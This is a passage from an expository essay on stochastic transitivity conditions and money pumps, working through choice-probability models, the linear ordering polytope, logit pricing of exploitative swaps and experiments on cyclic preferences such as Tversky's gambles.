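The bicycle story suggests giving each pair of options its own noise scale. The moderate utility model, which the psychologist Henry Halff proposed in 1976, does this with the formula:

p(A,B) = F((uA − uB)/d(A,B))

F is an increasing curve such as the logit, with F(0) equal to one half. The number d(A,B) measures how different the two options are, and so how hard they are to compare. A larger d moves the choice probability towards 50%.

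The model requires d to be a distance. It must be the same in both directions and positive for any two different options, and the direct route from A to C can't be longer than a detour through B, so d(A,C) is at most d(A,B) + d(B,C). He and Natenzon prove that a set of choice probabilities fits this model if and only if it satisfies their strict version of MST, so a researcher only has to check that condition.

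One half of the theorem can be shown by thinking of each utility gap as a number of kilometres and each d as a number of hours, which makes the ratio in the formula a speed. Suppose A has the highest utility and C the lowest. A trip from A to C through B covers both gaps, and its average speed is at least that of the slower leg. The direct trip from A to C covers the same number of kilometres in the same time or less, so it is at least as fast as the trip through B. Since F rises with speed, p(A,C) is at least as high as the lower of p(A,B) and p(B,C).

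For example, suppose the gaps between A and B and between B and C are both 1, while d(A,B) is 1 and d(B,C) is 2. The ratios are then 1 and 0.5, which a logit curve turns into probabilities of 73% and 62%. The gap between A and C is 2 and d(A,C) can be at most 3, so their ratio is at least 2/3 and p(A,C) is at least 66%. If d(A,C) is exactly 3, the chooser meets MST because 66% is above 62%, but fails SST because it is below 73%. Without the limit on d(A,C), p(A,C) could be arbitrarily close to 50%.

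The other half of the theorem is that suitable utilities and distances exist for any choice probabilities that meet MST. He and Natenzon prove this by constructing them. Many sets of utilities and distances fit the same data, but some comparisons are the same in all of them. In particular, every failure of SST shows that one pair is closer together than another. In the lottery experiment, the dominating lottery must be closer to the safer lottery than to the risky one.

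In the bicycle example, suppose the bell adds 0.1 to the utility and the pony has the same utility as the plain bicycle. Suppose also that the distance between the two bicycles is 0.02 and the distance from each bicycle to the pony is 1. With a logit curve, the child picks the bicycle with the bell over the plain one 99% of the time, and over the pony 52% of the time.

Distances of this kind arise when errors are correlated. On a day when the child feels like cycling, both bicycles seem more attractive. This shared error cancels out when the child compares the bicycles with each other, but not when the child compares one of them with the pony. If the errors are normally distributed, the noise scale for a pair is the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors, and such standard deviations obey the rule about detours. A probit model with correlated errors therefore satisfies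 MST, and so does one with independent errors of different sizes. He and Natenzon show that the distance-based model also covers elimination by aspects, a theory in which features shared by two options don't affect the choice between them.

### A ranking that agrees with every majority

Some comparisons may be difficult for reasons that don't behave like distances. For example, the chooser from the last section ranks A, B, C but makes mistakes 40% of the time on A against C and only 5% of the time on the other two pairs. The resulting choice probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.60 meet WST but fail MST.

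WST holds if and only if some ranking, possibly with ties, agrees with every majority. Call A "at least as good as" B if the chooser picks A over B at least half the time. For any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. WST makes this relation transitive, so one can list the options from best to worst and give each a utility that matches its place. Conversely, if such a ranking exists and A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C, so the chooser picks A over C at least half the time.

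He and Natenzon note that if their model drops the rule about detours and lets d take any positive value for each pair, its formula can reproduce every set of choice probabilities that meets WST, and no others. For example, it then permits 0.95, 0.95 and 0.51, whereas MST would require the third probability to be at least 0.95.

Anyone with a single true ranking and an error rate below one half on every pair satisfies WST, however much the error rate varies across pairs. A real failure of WST therefore rules out all such explanations, which makes it stronger evidence than a failure of SST or MST. But it doesn't rule out consistent preferences, since the advisor who always picked the nearest meeting place had a consistent ranking every day and still failed WST because her ranking rotated.

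Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2010), in *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, give this as their main reason for abandoning WST as a model of an individual's transitive preferences. They also object that it treats a probability of 0.51 the same as one of 0.99. Their criticism is right if someone's ranking may change from one choice to the next. If the hypothesis is that the chooser has one ranking and sometimes makes mistakes, WST is still the appropriate condition, and the size of the majority matters less.

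### The triangle inequality

The condition that Regenwetter and his co-authors prefer is the triangle inequality. As the last section showed, every mixture of rankings keeps p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A) between 1 and 2. The upper limit is easier to use in this form:

p(A,C) ≥ p(A,B) + p(B,C) − 1

Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate it with a second advisor, who picks the alumni centre (A) over the library (B) 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop (C) 90% of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70% of the time. Every majority agrees with the ranking A, B, C, so these choices look more sensible than the first advisor's, but no schedule of classes could produce them if he always picks the nearest place. He is nearer to B than to A at most 10% of the time, and nearer to C than to B at most 10% of the time. So at least 80% of the time, A is nearer than B and B is nearer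 than C, and he should pick A over C.

The lower limit can be written as p(A,C) ≤ p(A,B) + p(B,C). This is called the triangle inequality because it has the same form as the rule that a direct route is no longer than a detour. It applies to the choice probabilities, whereas the triangle inequality in the moderate utility model applies to the distances d.

Neither WST nor the triangle inequality implies the other. If p(A,B) = 0.9, p(B,C) = 0.9 and p(A,C) = 0.5, the choices satisfy WST, but p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A) = 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.5 = 2.3, which is above the triangle inequality's limit of 2. Conversely, if A is chosen over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability 2/3, the sum is exactly 2, which the triangle inequality allows, but the choices violate WST. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, therefore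 test language models' choices against each condition separately.

MST, however, does imply the triangle inequality. MST requires p(A,C) to be at least the lower of p(A,B) and p(B,C). Since neither of these can be above 1, the lower one is always at least p(A,B) + p(B,C) − 1. Anyone who fails the triangle inequality therefore fails MST and SST as well. The chooser with error rates of 5%, 5% and 40% is an example, with a total of 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.40 = 2.3, which is above the limit of 2.

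### The linear ordering polytope

For three options, the triangle inequality is a complete test. If the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A total between 1 and 2, some mixture of rankings produces exactly those probabilities. The three probabilities are a point in a cube with sides of length 1. Each of the cube's eight corners represents a chooser who always gives the same answers. Six corners are rankings and two are cycles. A mixture of rankings is a weighted average of the six ranking corners, so the possible mixtures fill the solid that has those six corners. The two limits of the triangle inequality are the faces that separate this solid from the two cycles.

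Mathematicians call the solid the linear ordering polytope. A linear order is a ranking without ties, and a polytope is a shape with flat faces in any number of dimensions. Five options give ten pairs and 120 rankings, so the polytope has ten dimensions and 120 corners.

For up to five options, checking the triangle inequality for every set of three is enough. Five options give 20 such inequalities, plus the requirement that every probability lies between 0 and 1. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* reports that the full list for six options has 910 constraints. The list has 87,472 for seven options and at least 488 million for eight. A researcher can test one set of data without the whole list, because a computer can check directly whether a given point is an average of the corners.

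The extra constraints are needed because larger sets can contain conflicts that don't appear in any set of three options. He and Natenzon give an example with six options. Some of the choices are certain, and any ranking consistent with them can satisfy at most one of three statements: option 3 is above 4, option 5 is above 1, and option 6 is above 2. In any mixture of rankings, the probabilities of these statements must therefore add up to at most 1. In the example each probability is close to one half, even though every set of three options satisfies MST.

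Si finds that a mixture of rankings can always produce choice probabilities that satisfy SST when there are at most six options, but not always when there are more. In her seven-option example, the chooser picks almost at random between options that are one or two places apart, and almost always picks the better of two options that are three or more places apart. These probabilities satisfy SST, but no mixture of rankings can produce them. Every fixed-utility noise model is a mixture of rankings, so no such model can produce them either. A researcher with seven or more options could therefore confirm SST for every triple and still be wrong to conclude that the chooser has fixed utilities with independent, identical errors.

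### How much each condition excludes

One can compare how strict the conditions are by the share of all possible choice probabilities each one allows. With three options, this is a share of the cube's volume, which can be found with simple geometry.

Cutting the cube in half along each side gives eight smaller cubes, one for each pattern of majorities. Two of the patterns are cycles, so WST holds in the other six, or 75% of the cube. Within those six, SST holds when the top option's majority over the bottom one is the largest of the three majorities. This is true in a third of their volume, or 25% of the whole cube. MST holds when that majority isn't the smallest, which is true in two thirds of their volume, or 50% of the whole cube. The triangle inequality cuts off a pyramid at each of the two cyclic corners. Each pyramid takes up a sixth of the cube, so two thirds remains. WST and the triangle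 inequality both hold in 62.5% of the cube.

The shares fall quickly as the number of options grows, as Si calculates:

| Options | SST | MST | WST | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 50% | 75% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 9% | 37.5% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.002% | 0.5% | 12% | 5% |

With five options, 95% of all possible sets of choice probabilities would contradict the mixture model. This suggests that the model is not difficult to reject in that case, contrary to what the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden wrote in 1995. Only 2.9% of the sets meet both WST and the triangle inequality. An experiment with five options therefore tests either condition much more strictly than one with three.

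The shares don't measure how likely a real person is to fail, because real choice probabilities aren't spread evenly over the cube. In the group's pooled choices from the snack experiment, 26% of all sets of five snacks fail WST and none fails the triangle inequality, although the triangle inequality admits less than half as much of the cube as WST does. Si takes this as evidence that differences in taste explain the data better than difficult comparisons do.

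That is plausible given what the same people said about Fruit Snacks and M&M's, but sampling error is also less likely to produce apparent violations of the triangle inequality than of WST here. When a group is evenly divided on every pair, the true probabilities are all 0.5. This is on the boundary of WST, where a small sampling error can reverse a majority. The three probabilities sum to 1.5, halfway between the limits of the triangle inequality. M&M's, Fruit Snacks and Reese's form a majority cycle in the data, but each majority is only 18 people out of 31, and a fair coin would give at least 18 heads in 31 tosses about 24% of the time.

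### Reading a failure

Even if sampling error isn't the cause, a failure of both WST and the triangle inequality doesn't prove that anyone has a cyclic preference. In Si's example, p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both 0.65 and p(A,C) is 0.1, so the majorities form a cycle and p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A) is 2.2. But these are averages for two people who each have a single ranking and find some pairs harder than others. In the same order, one person's probabilities are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, which agree with the ranking C, A, B, and the other's are 0.4, 0.9 and 0.1, which agree with B, C, A.

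Averages of this kind are also bounded. For anyone who satisfies WST, at least one of the three choice probabilities around a three-option cycle is one half or less, so their total can't exceed 2.5. The same argument applied to the reverse cycle shows that the total can't fall below 0.5. Both bounds also hold for the average of any number of such people. A perfectly cyclic chooser has a total of 3 or 0, depending on the direction of the cycle.

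Experiments usually don't let people say that they have no preference. Suppose someone prefers A to B but has no view about how C compares with either. These preferences aren't intransitive, but if habit leads the person to pick B over C and C over A whenever forced to choose, the choices form a perfect cycle. For this reason, *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* warns that choices outside the polytope needn't come from intransitive preferences.

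The table assumes that the experimenter knows the true choice probabilities. It does not show how much a bookie could earn from each kind of failure, because that also depends on the fees.

| Failure | What it rules out | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| SST | Fixed utilities with independent, identical errors, and any other model in which one number per option determines the probabilities | One ranking, with similar or dominated options easier to compare; a group with different tastes |
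| MST | Noise scales that behave like distances | One ranking, with one pair unusually prone to error; a group with different tastes |
| WST | One ranking, with an error rate below one half on every pair | A mixture of consistent rankings, in one person or a group |
| Triangle inequality | Every mixture of rankings followed without error, if the mixture is the same for every pair | One ranking, with error rates that differ sharply between pairs |
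| WST and the triangle inequality | Both one ranking with errors and a mixture without errors | Several rankings, each followed with errors that differ between pairs |
| A total above 2.5 or below 0.5 | Any mixture of choosers who each meet WST | A cyclic preference; a habit that settles choices between options the person can't rank; a timetable that matches each question to a different ranking |

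## What a bookie earns from a noisy chooser

To calculate what a bookie can earn, suppose that each item has a fixed money value to the chooser, and that the chooser's errors follow the logit formula with a noise scale in dollars. The chooser draws a new error for every offer and judges each offer as if it were the last. The bookie knows the values and the noise scale and can repeat an offer as often as necessary. The results below follow from these assumptions, most of which favor the bookie. A later step drops one of them.

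### A loop at ten cents a swap

Suppose A, B and C are worth $10, $9 and $8 to a chooser whose noise scale is $1. The chooser starts with C. The bookie offers B for C, then A for B, then C for A, charges 10 cents for each swap, and repeats any offer the chooser refuses.

Swapping C for B gains the chooser $1 in value for a 10-cent fee, a net gain of 90 cents, so the logit formula gives a 71% chance of acceptance. The same is true of swapping B for A. Swapping A for C loses the chooser $2 in value plus the fee, so the chance of acceptance is 11%. On average, the bookie needs 1.4 offers to complete each upward swap and 9.2 to complete the downward one, or about 12 offers per loop. Each loop earns the bookie 30 cents, or 2.5 cents per offer.

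A truly cyclic chooser with the same noise prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by $1. It accepts each offer 71% of the time, so a loop takes about four offers and the bookie earns 7.1 cents per offer on average. If making an offer costs the bookie 3 cents, the bookie loses half a cent per offer on the transitive chooser and makes 4.1 cents per offer on the cyclic one.

With less noise, the difference is larger. At a noise scale of 50 cents, the transitive chooser agrees to swap A for C about once in 68 offers, so a loop takes 70 offers and the bookie earns 0.4 cents per offer. The cyclic chooser now accepts 86% of the time, so the bookie earns 8.6 cents per offer.

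But a 10-cent fee is low for this chooser. The best uniform fee for this loop is $1.12 a swap. At that fee, the transitive chooser accepts less often, but the bookie earns 12 cents an offer, well above the 3-cent cost. So the chooser seemed resistant partly because the bookie charged too little.

### The best price

A swap's overcharge is the fee minus the gain in money value. When the bookie charged 10 cents to replace C with B, the overcharge was minus 90 cents, which is a 90-cent discount. The next swap had the same discount, and the swap from A to C had an overcharge of $2.10. The three overcharges add up to 30 cents, the same as the three fees, because the differences in value cancel out around a loop. In effect, the bookie gave $1.80 in discounts for a chance to collect $2.10.

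With an overcharge of g and a noise scale of s, the chooser accepts with probability 1/(1 + exp(g/s)). The bookie's expected profit per offer is therefore:

g / (1 + exp(g/s))

If the overcharge g is zero, the chooser accepts half the time and the bookie makes nothing. A higher overcharge earns more on each sale but leads to fewer sales. Setting the derivative of the expected profit to zero gives (g/s − 1) exp(g/s) = 1, so the profit is highest at g = 1.28s. The chooser then accepts 22% of the time, and the bookie earns an average of about 0.28s per offer.

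The bookie's problem is the standard one of a monopolist selling to a logit customer. *Solving Share Equations in Logit Models Using the LambertW Function* (Aravindakshan and Ratchford, 2011) solves it for any production cost, and its formula gives the bookie's price if the seller's cost is set equal to what the item is worth to the customer. The Lambert W function is the inverse of w·exp(w), and the 0.28 is its value at 1/e.

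The bookie can earn at most 27.8 cents an offer from the chooser with $1 of noise, eleven times the income from the 10-cent loop. To do so, the bookie would charge $2.28 to swap the chooser's C for B and another $2.28 to swap B for A, then pay the chooser 72 cents to take C back. Each loop would take about 14 offers and earn $3.84.

### Why the cycle adds nothing

The bookie profits by selling overpriced goods to people who sometimes misjudge them, and the formula for expected profit doesn't depend on which goods are involved. Every swap in the loop therefore has the same maximum expected profit, so the bookie gains nothing by linking the swaps. A bookie who can obtain B for what it is worth to the chooser could offer B for C to one noisy chooser after another and earn the same 27.8 cents per offer.

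*Stochastic Models in Experimental Economics* (Monroe, 2018) describes a "stochastic money pump" with one lottery ticket, which has an even chance of paying 10 or 100 and is worth 55 to the subject. An experimenter offers to sell the ticket for 55.50 and, if the subject buys it, to buy it back for 54.50. Beth, one of Monroe's imaginary subjects, has logit errors and agrees to each trade 40.8% of the time, so the experimenter completes both trades and gains 1 unit of money about 17% of the time.

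Beth's noise scale is 1.35, so the experimenter's margin is too small. The experimenter would profit most by selling to her at about 56.73 and buying from her at about 53.27. Beth would accept each offer only 22% of the time, but the experimenter's average profit per offer would rise from 0.20 to 0.38.

Even a chooser with no noise can lose nearly everything without a preference cycle. Monroe's example is a Shel Silverstein poem in which a boy trades a dollar for two quarters, the quarters for three dimes, the dimes for four nickels, and the nickels for five pennies. He always prefers more coins to fewer, and this transitive preference costs him 95 cents. Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008), in *Money Pumps in the Market*, study people who buy a lottery whenever one previous buyer had a good experience with it. A trader can profit from them with a single harmful offer, again without a preference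 cycle.

### Costs per offer and costs per trade

The bookie may have expenses on every offer, such as the value of the time it takes, or only on completed trades, such as delivery charges. In the 10-cent loop, this difference determines whether the bookie makes money. A cost of 3 cents per offer exceeds the income of 2.5 cents per offer, so the bookie makes a loss. If the 3 cents applies only to completed trades, it takes 9 of the 30 cents that each loop brings in and leaves a profit of nearly 1.8 cents per offer.

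When the bookie sets the best price, any cost per offer is subtracted from the 0.28s, so the bookie can profit only if the noise scale is more than about 3.6 times that cost. If each offer costs 3 cents, a bookie of this kind can't profit from a chooser whose noise scale is below about 11 cents, whatever the sequence of offers.

A cost to the bookie on each completed trade never fully protects the chooser, because the bookie can raise the price and wait for a larger error. In Aravindakshan and Ratchford's formula, this cost is added to the cost of the item. If the noise scale is $1 and each trade costs the bookie $1, the most profitable overcharge rises to $2.12, the chooser accepts 11% of the time, and the bookie earns 12 cents an offer. If each trade costs $3, the bookie earns about 1.8 cents an offer. The effort the chooser has to put into a swap has the same effect, since it lowers what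 the chooser will pay.

A noisy chooser's safety from a bookie depends as much on the cost of making an offer as on the chooser's own consistency. If offers are free, a bookie can profit from even a very small amount of noise. For example, a bookie who makes a million automated offers to a chooser with a noise scale of 1 cent earns about $2,785 if there are no costs. A charge of 3 cents per completed trade reduces this to about $180, while a charge of 0.3 cents per offer makes the scheme unprofitable.

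### What happens as noise vanishes

At the best price, the bookie always earns 0.28s from a transitive chooser, so the income falls in proportion to the noise and is zero when there is no noise. A cyclic chooser can lose money without making a mistake. If the chooser prefers each new item by $1 and has no noise, the bookie can charge 99 cents for every swap and the chooser will always accept.

Aravindakshan and Ratchford's formula also covers the cyclic chooser, with $1 as the value of each swap. The best income per offer is:

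| Noise scale | Transitive chooser | Cyclic chooser with $1 preferences |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $2.78 | $3.01 |
| $1 | 27.8 cents | 56.7 cents |
| 10 cents | 2.8 cents | 70.5 cents |
| 1 cent | 0.3 cents | 94.5 cents |

When the noise scale is ten times the strength of the preference, the cycle adds only 8% to the bookie's income. A bookie who earned $3 per offer from someone this noisy would have very little evidence that the person had cyclic preferences. When the noise scale is a hundredth of the preference's strength, nearly all the income comes from the cycle.

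When noise is low, the bookie also needs a different pricing strategy for each of the two choosers. *An exact pricing algorithm for revenue maximization under the logit demand function* (Nayeem, Abbaas and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under reasonable assumptions, a seller should charge less than the even-odds price, at which the customer is equally likely to accept or refuse and demand is most sensitive to price. For the cyclic chooser with 10 cents of noise, lowering the fee from $1 to 80 cents raises acceptance from 50% to 88% and the bookie's income from 50 to 70.5 cents an offer. But for a transitive chooser, the even-odds price includes no overcharge and earns the bookie nothing, so the bookie has to charge more and rely on the chooser's mistakes.

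A cyclic preference is worth pumping only if it is strong enough. If offers cost 3 cents each, a noiseless chooser who would pay at most 2 cents for each step is as safe as a transitive one. *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump*, a forum post, describes an extreme case in which an agent's cyclic preferences are weaker than any fee that could physically be charged. The agent would go round the loop any number of times for free but would never pay, and the post concludes that it is almost indistinguishable from an agent indifferent between the items.

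### Which failures of transitivity a bookie can use

Suppose a chooser has one money value for each item and makes symmetric errors. The chooser will then mistakenly accept an offer with a positive overcharge less than half the time. The fees around a loop add up to the same total as the overcharges, so a bookie can make money from a loop only if at least one offer has a positive overcharge. The bookie therefore can't make money from a loop in which every offer has at least an even chance of being accepted.

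If a chooser violates weak stochastic transitivity (WST), their majority choices form a cycle, so they accept each free swap around it more than half the time. They will usually do the same if the bookie adds a small enough fee, so it is useful for a bookie to know that a chooser really violates WST.

A failure of strong stochastic transitivity (SST) alone is much less useful to a bookie. In the moderate utility model that He and Natenzon study, each item has one utility, but some pairs are noisier than others. The bound of 0.28s still applies, where s is the noise scale for the pair on offer. Suppose one unit of utility is worth $100 to the child who found it easy to compare two bicycles but hard to compare a bicycle with a pony. The noise scale is $100 for a bicycle against the pony and $2 for one bicycle against the other. A shopkeeper could make up to $28 an offer by overcharging for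 the pony, but only 56 cents by overcharging for the bell. The shopkeeper can learn from the SST failure which comparison is noisier, but would earn nothing from it if the noise disappeared.

This assumes that the money values add up, which a consistent ranking doesn't guarantee. A noiseless chooser might prefer A to B by $1 and B to C by $1, but A to C by only 10 cents. The ranking is A, B, C, and the choices between items satisfy WST. The bookie can still charge 90 cents to replace C with B and 90 cents to replace B with A, then pay the chooser 20 cents to go back to C. The chooser agrees to all three swaps and ends up $1.60 poorer. The cycle appears only when the options include cash as well as items.

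With $1 of noise, this chooser would pick A over B and B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 52% of the time. Someone whose values add up, with A worth $2 more than C, could produce the same figures if they found A and C very hard to compare. An experimenter can tell the two choosers apart only by offering money. The one whose values add up would pick A and C equally often when C comes with $2, and the pumpable chooser would do so when C comes with only 10 cents. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) gives the equivalent condition for shopping data. A consumer's purchases are free of money pumps exactly when they satisfy cyclical monotonicity, a condition on the sums of money around every loop, not just on which option the consumer prefers.

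### Rankings that change between offers

A chooser who follows several rankings may be almost immune to a loop or may keep paying forever, depending on how long each ranking lasts. In a *Psychological Review* article, Birnbaum describes how long a ranking lasts as the main difference between two approaches to testing transitivity. Regenwetter and his co-authors assume that people draw a new ranking for each choice, while Birnbaum and Gutierrez assume that people keep one set of true preferences throughout a block of trials but make random errors in their choices.

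Suppose the chooser holds C, draws one of Condorcet's three rankings, and keeps that ranking throughout. With the ranking A, B, C, the chooser pays to swap C for B, pays again to swap B for A, and refuses to return to C. With B, C, A, the chooser pays once and stops at B. With C, A, B, the chooser never pays. The bookie therefore collects at most two fees on three items, and one on average. With n items, the maximum is n − 1 fees. Each fee gets the chooser an item they like better, as in an ordinary purchase.

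If the chooser draws a new one of these rankings for every offer, it accepts each swap in the loop with probability two-thirds, provided each preference is worth more than the fee. A 10-cent fee then earns the bookie 6.7 cents an offer, close to the 7.1 cents from the noisy cyclic chooser. If neighbouring items in a ranking always differ by at least $1, the bookie can charge 99 cents and earn 66 cents an offer. The bookie can also profit without a majority cycle. If all six rankings are equally likely, the chooser accepts any swap half the time, and a 10-cent fee earns 5 cents an offer in either direction around the loop. A chooser with fixed utilities and noise also draws a new ranking from a mixture at every offer, so it too never stops paying.

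Between these extremes, the bookie's income depends on how often the ranking changes. If each ranking lasts for 20 offers, the bookie collects at most two fees per ranking. With a 10-cent fee, that is at most 1 cent an offer, which doesn't cover a cost of 3 cents an offer. A bookie who could tell when the ranking had changed would do better by making a few offers after each change and then waiting for the next one.

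The same reasoning applies to errors. In the 10-cent loop, the bookie counted on about nine attempts to move the chooser from A to C. If the chooser misjudges A and C in the same way all afternoon, they will give the same answer at every attempt.

A chooser whose rankings change may keep paying without being exploited. Suppose the student whose nearest meeting place changes with the day has to pay 10 cents each time she changes a booking. She might go round the three places every week and pay indefinitely, but she gets a shorter walk each time. A commenter in the forum thread *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* makes a similar point about benefits that outsiders can't easily see. A rational person who pays for such benefits could look exactly like the victim of a money pump.

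Monroe's lottery ticket example is harder to defend in this way. Another of his subjects, Amy, draws a new attitude to risk for each choice. She buys the ticket for 55.50 when she feels adventurous and sells it for 54.50 when she feels cautious, without ever finding out whether it wins. Each trade is an improvement by her preferences at the time, but together they leave her 1 unit poorer and without the ticket. Monroe argues that a model that counts this as a welfare gain is unsuitable for judging welfare, because any acceptable theory should say that people stripped of their assets are worse off. His argument seems right when the trades are minutes apart and the chooser never uses what they bought, but it is less convincing for the student, who uses each booking before she changes it.

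### Lapses and other large errors

The 0.28s bound relies on large mistakes being much rarer than small ones. This isn't true of lapses, which are random answers given at a fixed rate whatever is at stake. Suppose a chooser is otherwise perfectly consistent but answers at random 2% of the time. Half of those answers accept the offer, so the bookie can sell something worthless 1% of the time at any price. The bookie earns an average of $1 an offer by asking $100, and $100 an offer by asking $10,000. Average income keeps rising with the price, up to the most the chooser can pay.

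Monroe's third subject, Cate, shows how hard this can be to notice in a small trade. She has no logit noise but answers at random 81.6% of the time, so she accepts each offer for the lottery ticket 40.8% of the time, as often as Beth. If the experimenter raises the selling price from 55.50 to 65, Beth's chance of buying falls below one in a thousand, while Cate still buys as often as before. An experimenter who tested only small overcharges would judge the two equally exploitable and badly underestimate how much Cate could lose.

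The bookie collects an overcharge of g only when the chooser's error in favour of the swap is at least g. So for any distribution of errors, the bookie's average income can't exceed the average size of the favourable errors, counting all other errors as zero. For logit noise this limit is 0.69s, which a bookie would earn if they could see each favourable error as it happened and charge exactly that much. Income from lapses has no such limit because lapses act like errors of unlimited size.

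Real people probably lapse less often on a $10,000 purchase than on a 10-cent one, since a large price makes most people look again. Asking the chooser to confirm each purchase has a similar effect if the second answer is independent of the first. The chance of accepting by lapse then falls from 1% to 0.01%, and the income from the $100 offer falls from $1 to 1 cent. Against logit noise, confirmation cuts the bookie's maximum from 0.28s to about 0.08s. Confirmation is much less useful if whatever caused the first wrong answer also affects the second. A spending limit is even simpler. If the chooser can never pay more than $5, a 2% lapse rate costs them at most 5 cents an offer on average.

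Large amounts of ordinary logit noise can also be expensive. At a noise scale of $10, the bookie earns $2.78 per offer, far more than most offers cost to make. Noisy transitive choosers are hard to pump when their errors are small compared with the cost of making an offer, and there is no reason to expect such small errors in difficult decisions about expensive things.

### Finding the cycle

So far the bookie has known the chooser's preferences in advance. In practice the bookie has to learn them from the same noisy answers, and pays for each question.

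For a known set of three items, testing whether a chooser is cyclic or transitive can be cheap. The two choosers in the 10-cent loop differ most on the swap from A to C, which the transitive chooser accepts 11% of the time and the cyclic one 71% of the time. If the bookie asks about that swap five times, the cyclic chooser has an 85% chance of saying yes at least three times, and the transitive chooser has about a 1% chance. At 3 cents a question, the test costs 15 cents.

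But cyclic choosers may be rare. If one person in a hundred is truly cyclic and the rest are like the transitive chooser, fewer than half of those who pass the test are cyclic. If only one in a thousand is cyclic, the share falls to about 7%. The bookie could ask more questions, but each one adds to the cost.

Searching for a cycle is also expensive. Ten items have 45 pairs, so asking about each pair five times takes 225 questions and costs $6.75. At a profit of 4.1 cents an offer, the bookie would need more than 160 further offers to recover that money, even after finding a chooser with a cycle. During those offers, the chooser might learn from the losses or change their mind.

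In the preliminary draft *A Stronger Case for Transitive Preferences*, Turocy (2005) sees a weakness in the money-pump argument, because the right sequence of offers is unlikely to arise in nature by chance, and a strategic exploiter could create it only after finding out that a cycle exists. Turocy calls the information this requires "perhaps implausibly stringent". If cyclic choice had some advantage, evolution might therefore have favoured it despite the risk of exploitation.

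Turocy proves that cyclic choice has no advantage in at least one setting, where an agent repeatedly meets a random pair of goods, consumes one of them, and wants to achieve a certain long-run mix. An agent who switches at random between transitive rankings can reach any mix that a cyclic chooser can. For example, if all three pairs of the goods A, B and C are equally common, a cyclic chooser consumes each good a third of the time. So does an agent who uses the ranking A, B, C or its reverse with equal probability.

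The argument removes one possible benefit of cycles, but a chooser without cycles can still lose money. Someone who switches between a ranking and its reverse before every offer has no majority cycle, yet accepts any swap half the time and keeps paying the bookie.

A bookie can also learn from past purchases. In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum calculate how much an arbitrager could have made by taking the opposite side of a household's inconsistent grocery purchases. The amounts centre on about 6% of food spending, which they could not distinguish from the effect of measurement error. This is a good measure of how serious a past inconsistency was, but it is not a forecast of a bookie's earnings, because a household that bought by mistake may not make the same purchases at the same prices again.

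### Being left with the stock

In the 10-cent loop, the bookie loses money before making any. After the two upward swaps, the chooser has exchanged an item worth $8 for one worth $10 and paid only 20 cents. If the bookie values the items as the chooser does, the bookie is $1.80 behind and needs the chooser to accept an offer that they refuse 89% of the time. If the chooser stops trading here, the bookie needs the profit from six complete loops to recover the loss.

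If the chooser has a 2% chance of leaving after each offer, a bookie who relies on the loop loses money on average, even when making offers costs nothing. The break-even point is about 1.6%. A bookie who overcharges on every swap avoids this problem because each sale is profitable by itself, which is another reason to sell overpriced goods rather than rely on the loop.

The income of 7.1 cents an offer assumed that the chooser ignores everything that has already happened. But the cyclic chooser could also reasonably refuse the last swap if they have a rule of never paying to return to an item they have already held. Starting with C, they would pay for B, pay for A, and refuse to go back to C, although they would choose C over A in any other context. With three items, they can lose at most two fees.

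Cubitt and Sugden (2001), in *On money pumps*, develop a general framework for such cases. They formally define invulnerability to money pumps and also require "maximal opportunism", so that an agent can't qualify simply by refusing every trade. They show that behaviour can meet both requirements without satisfying any of the standard consistency assumptions, and that consistency follows only under two further conditions. They conclude, in a passage that Monroe quotes, that money-pump arguments fail in their original objectives.

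Their result concerns what vulnerability to a money pump can prove. It means that a bookie who has carefully established a cycle in pairwise choices can't assume the chooser will complete the loop. It doesn't make cyclic choosers safe in general, since someone who judges every offer in isolation will still lose money. The rule about returning to old items protects a noisy chooser less. It stops the loop, but the chooser can still pay $2.28 for a $1 improvement on the way.

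### Competing bookies

The analysis so far assumes that the bookie is a monopolist. In *Safety in Markets*, Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove that in a competitive market no consumer makes a sequence of trades that strictly reduces their endowment, even if they have unusual preferences or wrong beliefs about their own future behaviour. A rival can always offer a better deal to anyone a monopolist would exploit. In an earlier version, Yariv and Laibson (2004) add that when trading is costly, such losses are plausible only if people have inaccurate beliefs about how they will behave later.

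Their consumers have unusual preferences but don't make random errors, and competition may give less protection to a chooser who makes them. If two bookies offer the same swap and the chooser misjudges only the swap's value, the bookies will undercut each other until the overcharge is gone. But the chooser might misjudge each bookie's offer separately, as in the usual logit model with several sellers. Aravindakshan and Ratchford's formula for two competitors then gives an overcharge of 1.23s, only slightly below the 1.28s that a single bookie would charge. The chooser buys from each bookie 18% of the time and loses an average of 0.45s per round, more than the 0.28s lost to a single bookie.

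## Experiments on people: are the cycles real, and do they cost money?

To profit from cyclic preferences, and not just from mistakes, a bookie has to find people who have such preferences. Psychologists and economists have looked for them since the 1950s and still disagree about how often they have found them. They agree that people's answers sometimes form cycles, but not on whether errors and changing rankings explain all of those cycles.

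### Tversky's gambles

The best-known experiment is in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), by the psychologist Amos Tversky. He used five gambles, each with a single prize:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

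Participants saw the chances of winning as slices of a wheel, where a difference of 1/24 is easy to overlook. Tversky expected some people to ignore it when comparing neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize, so they would pick A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. But A and E differ by 4/24, which is too large to ignore, so the same people would pick E over A for its better chance of winning. He called this rule a lexicographic semiorder.

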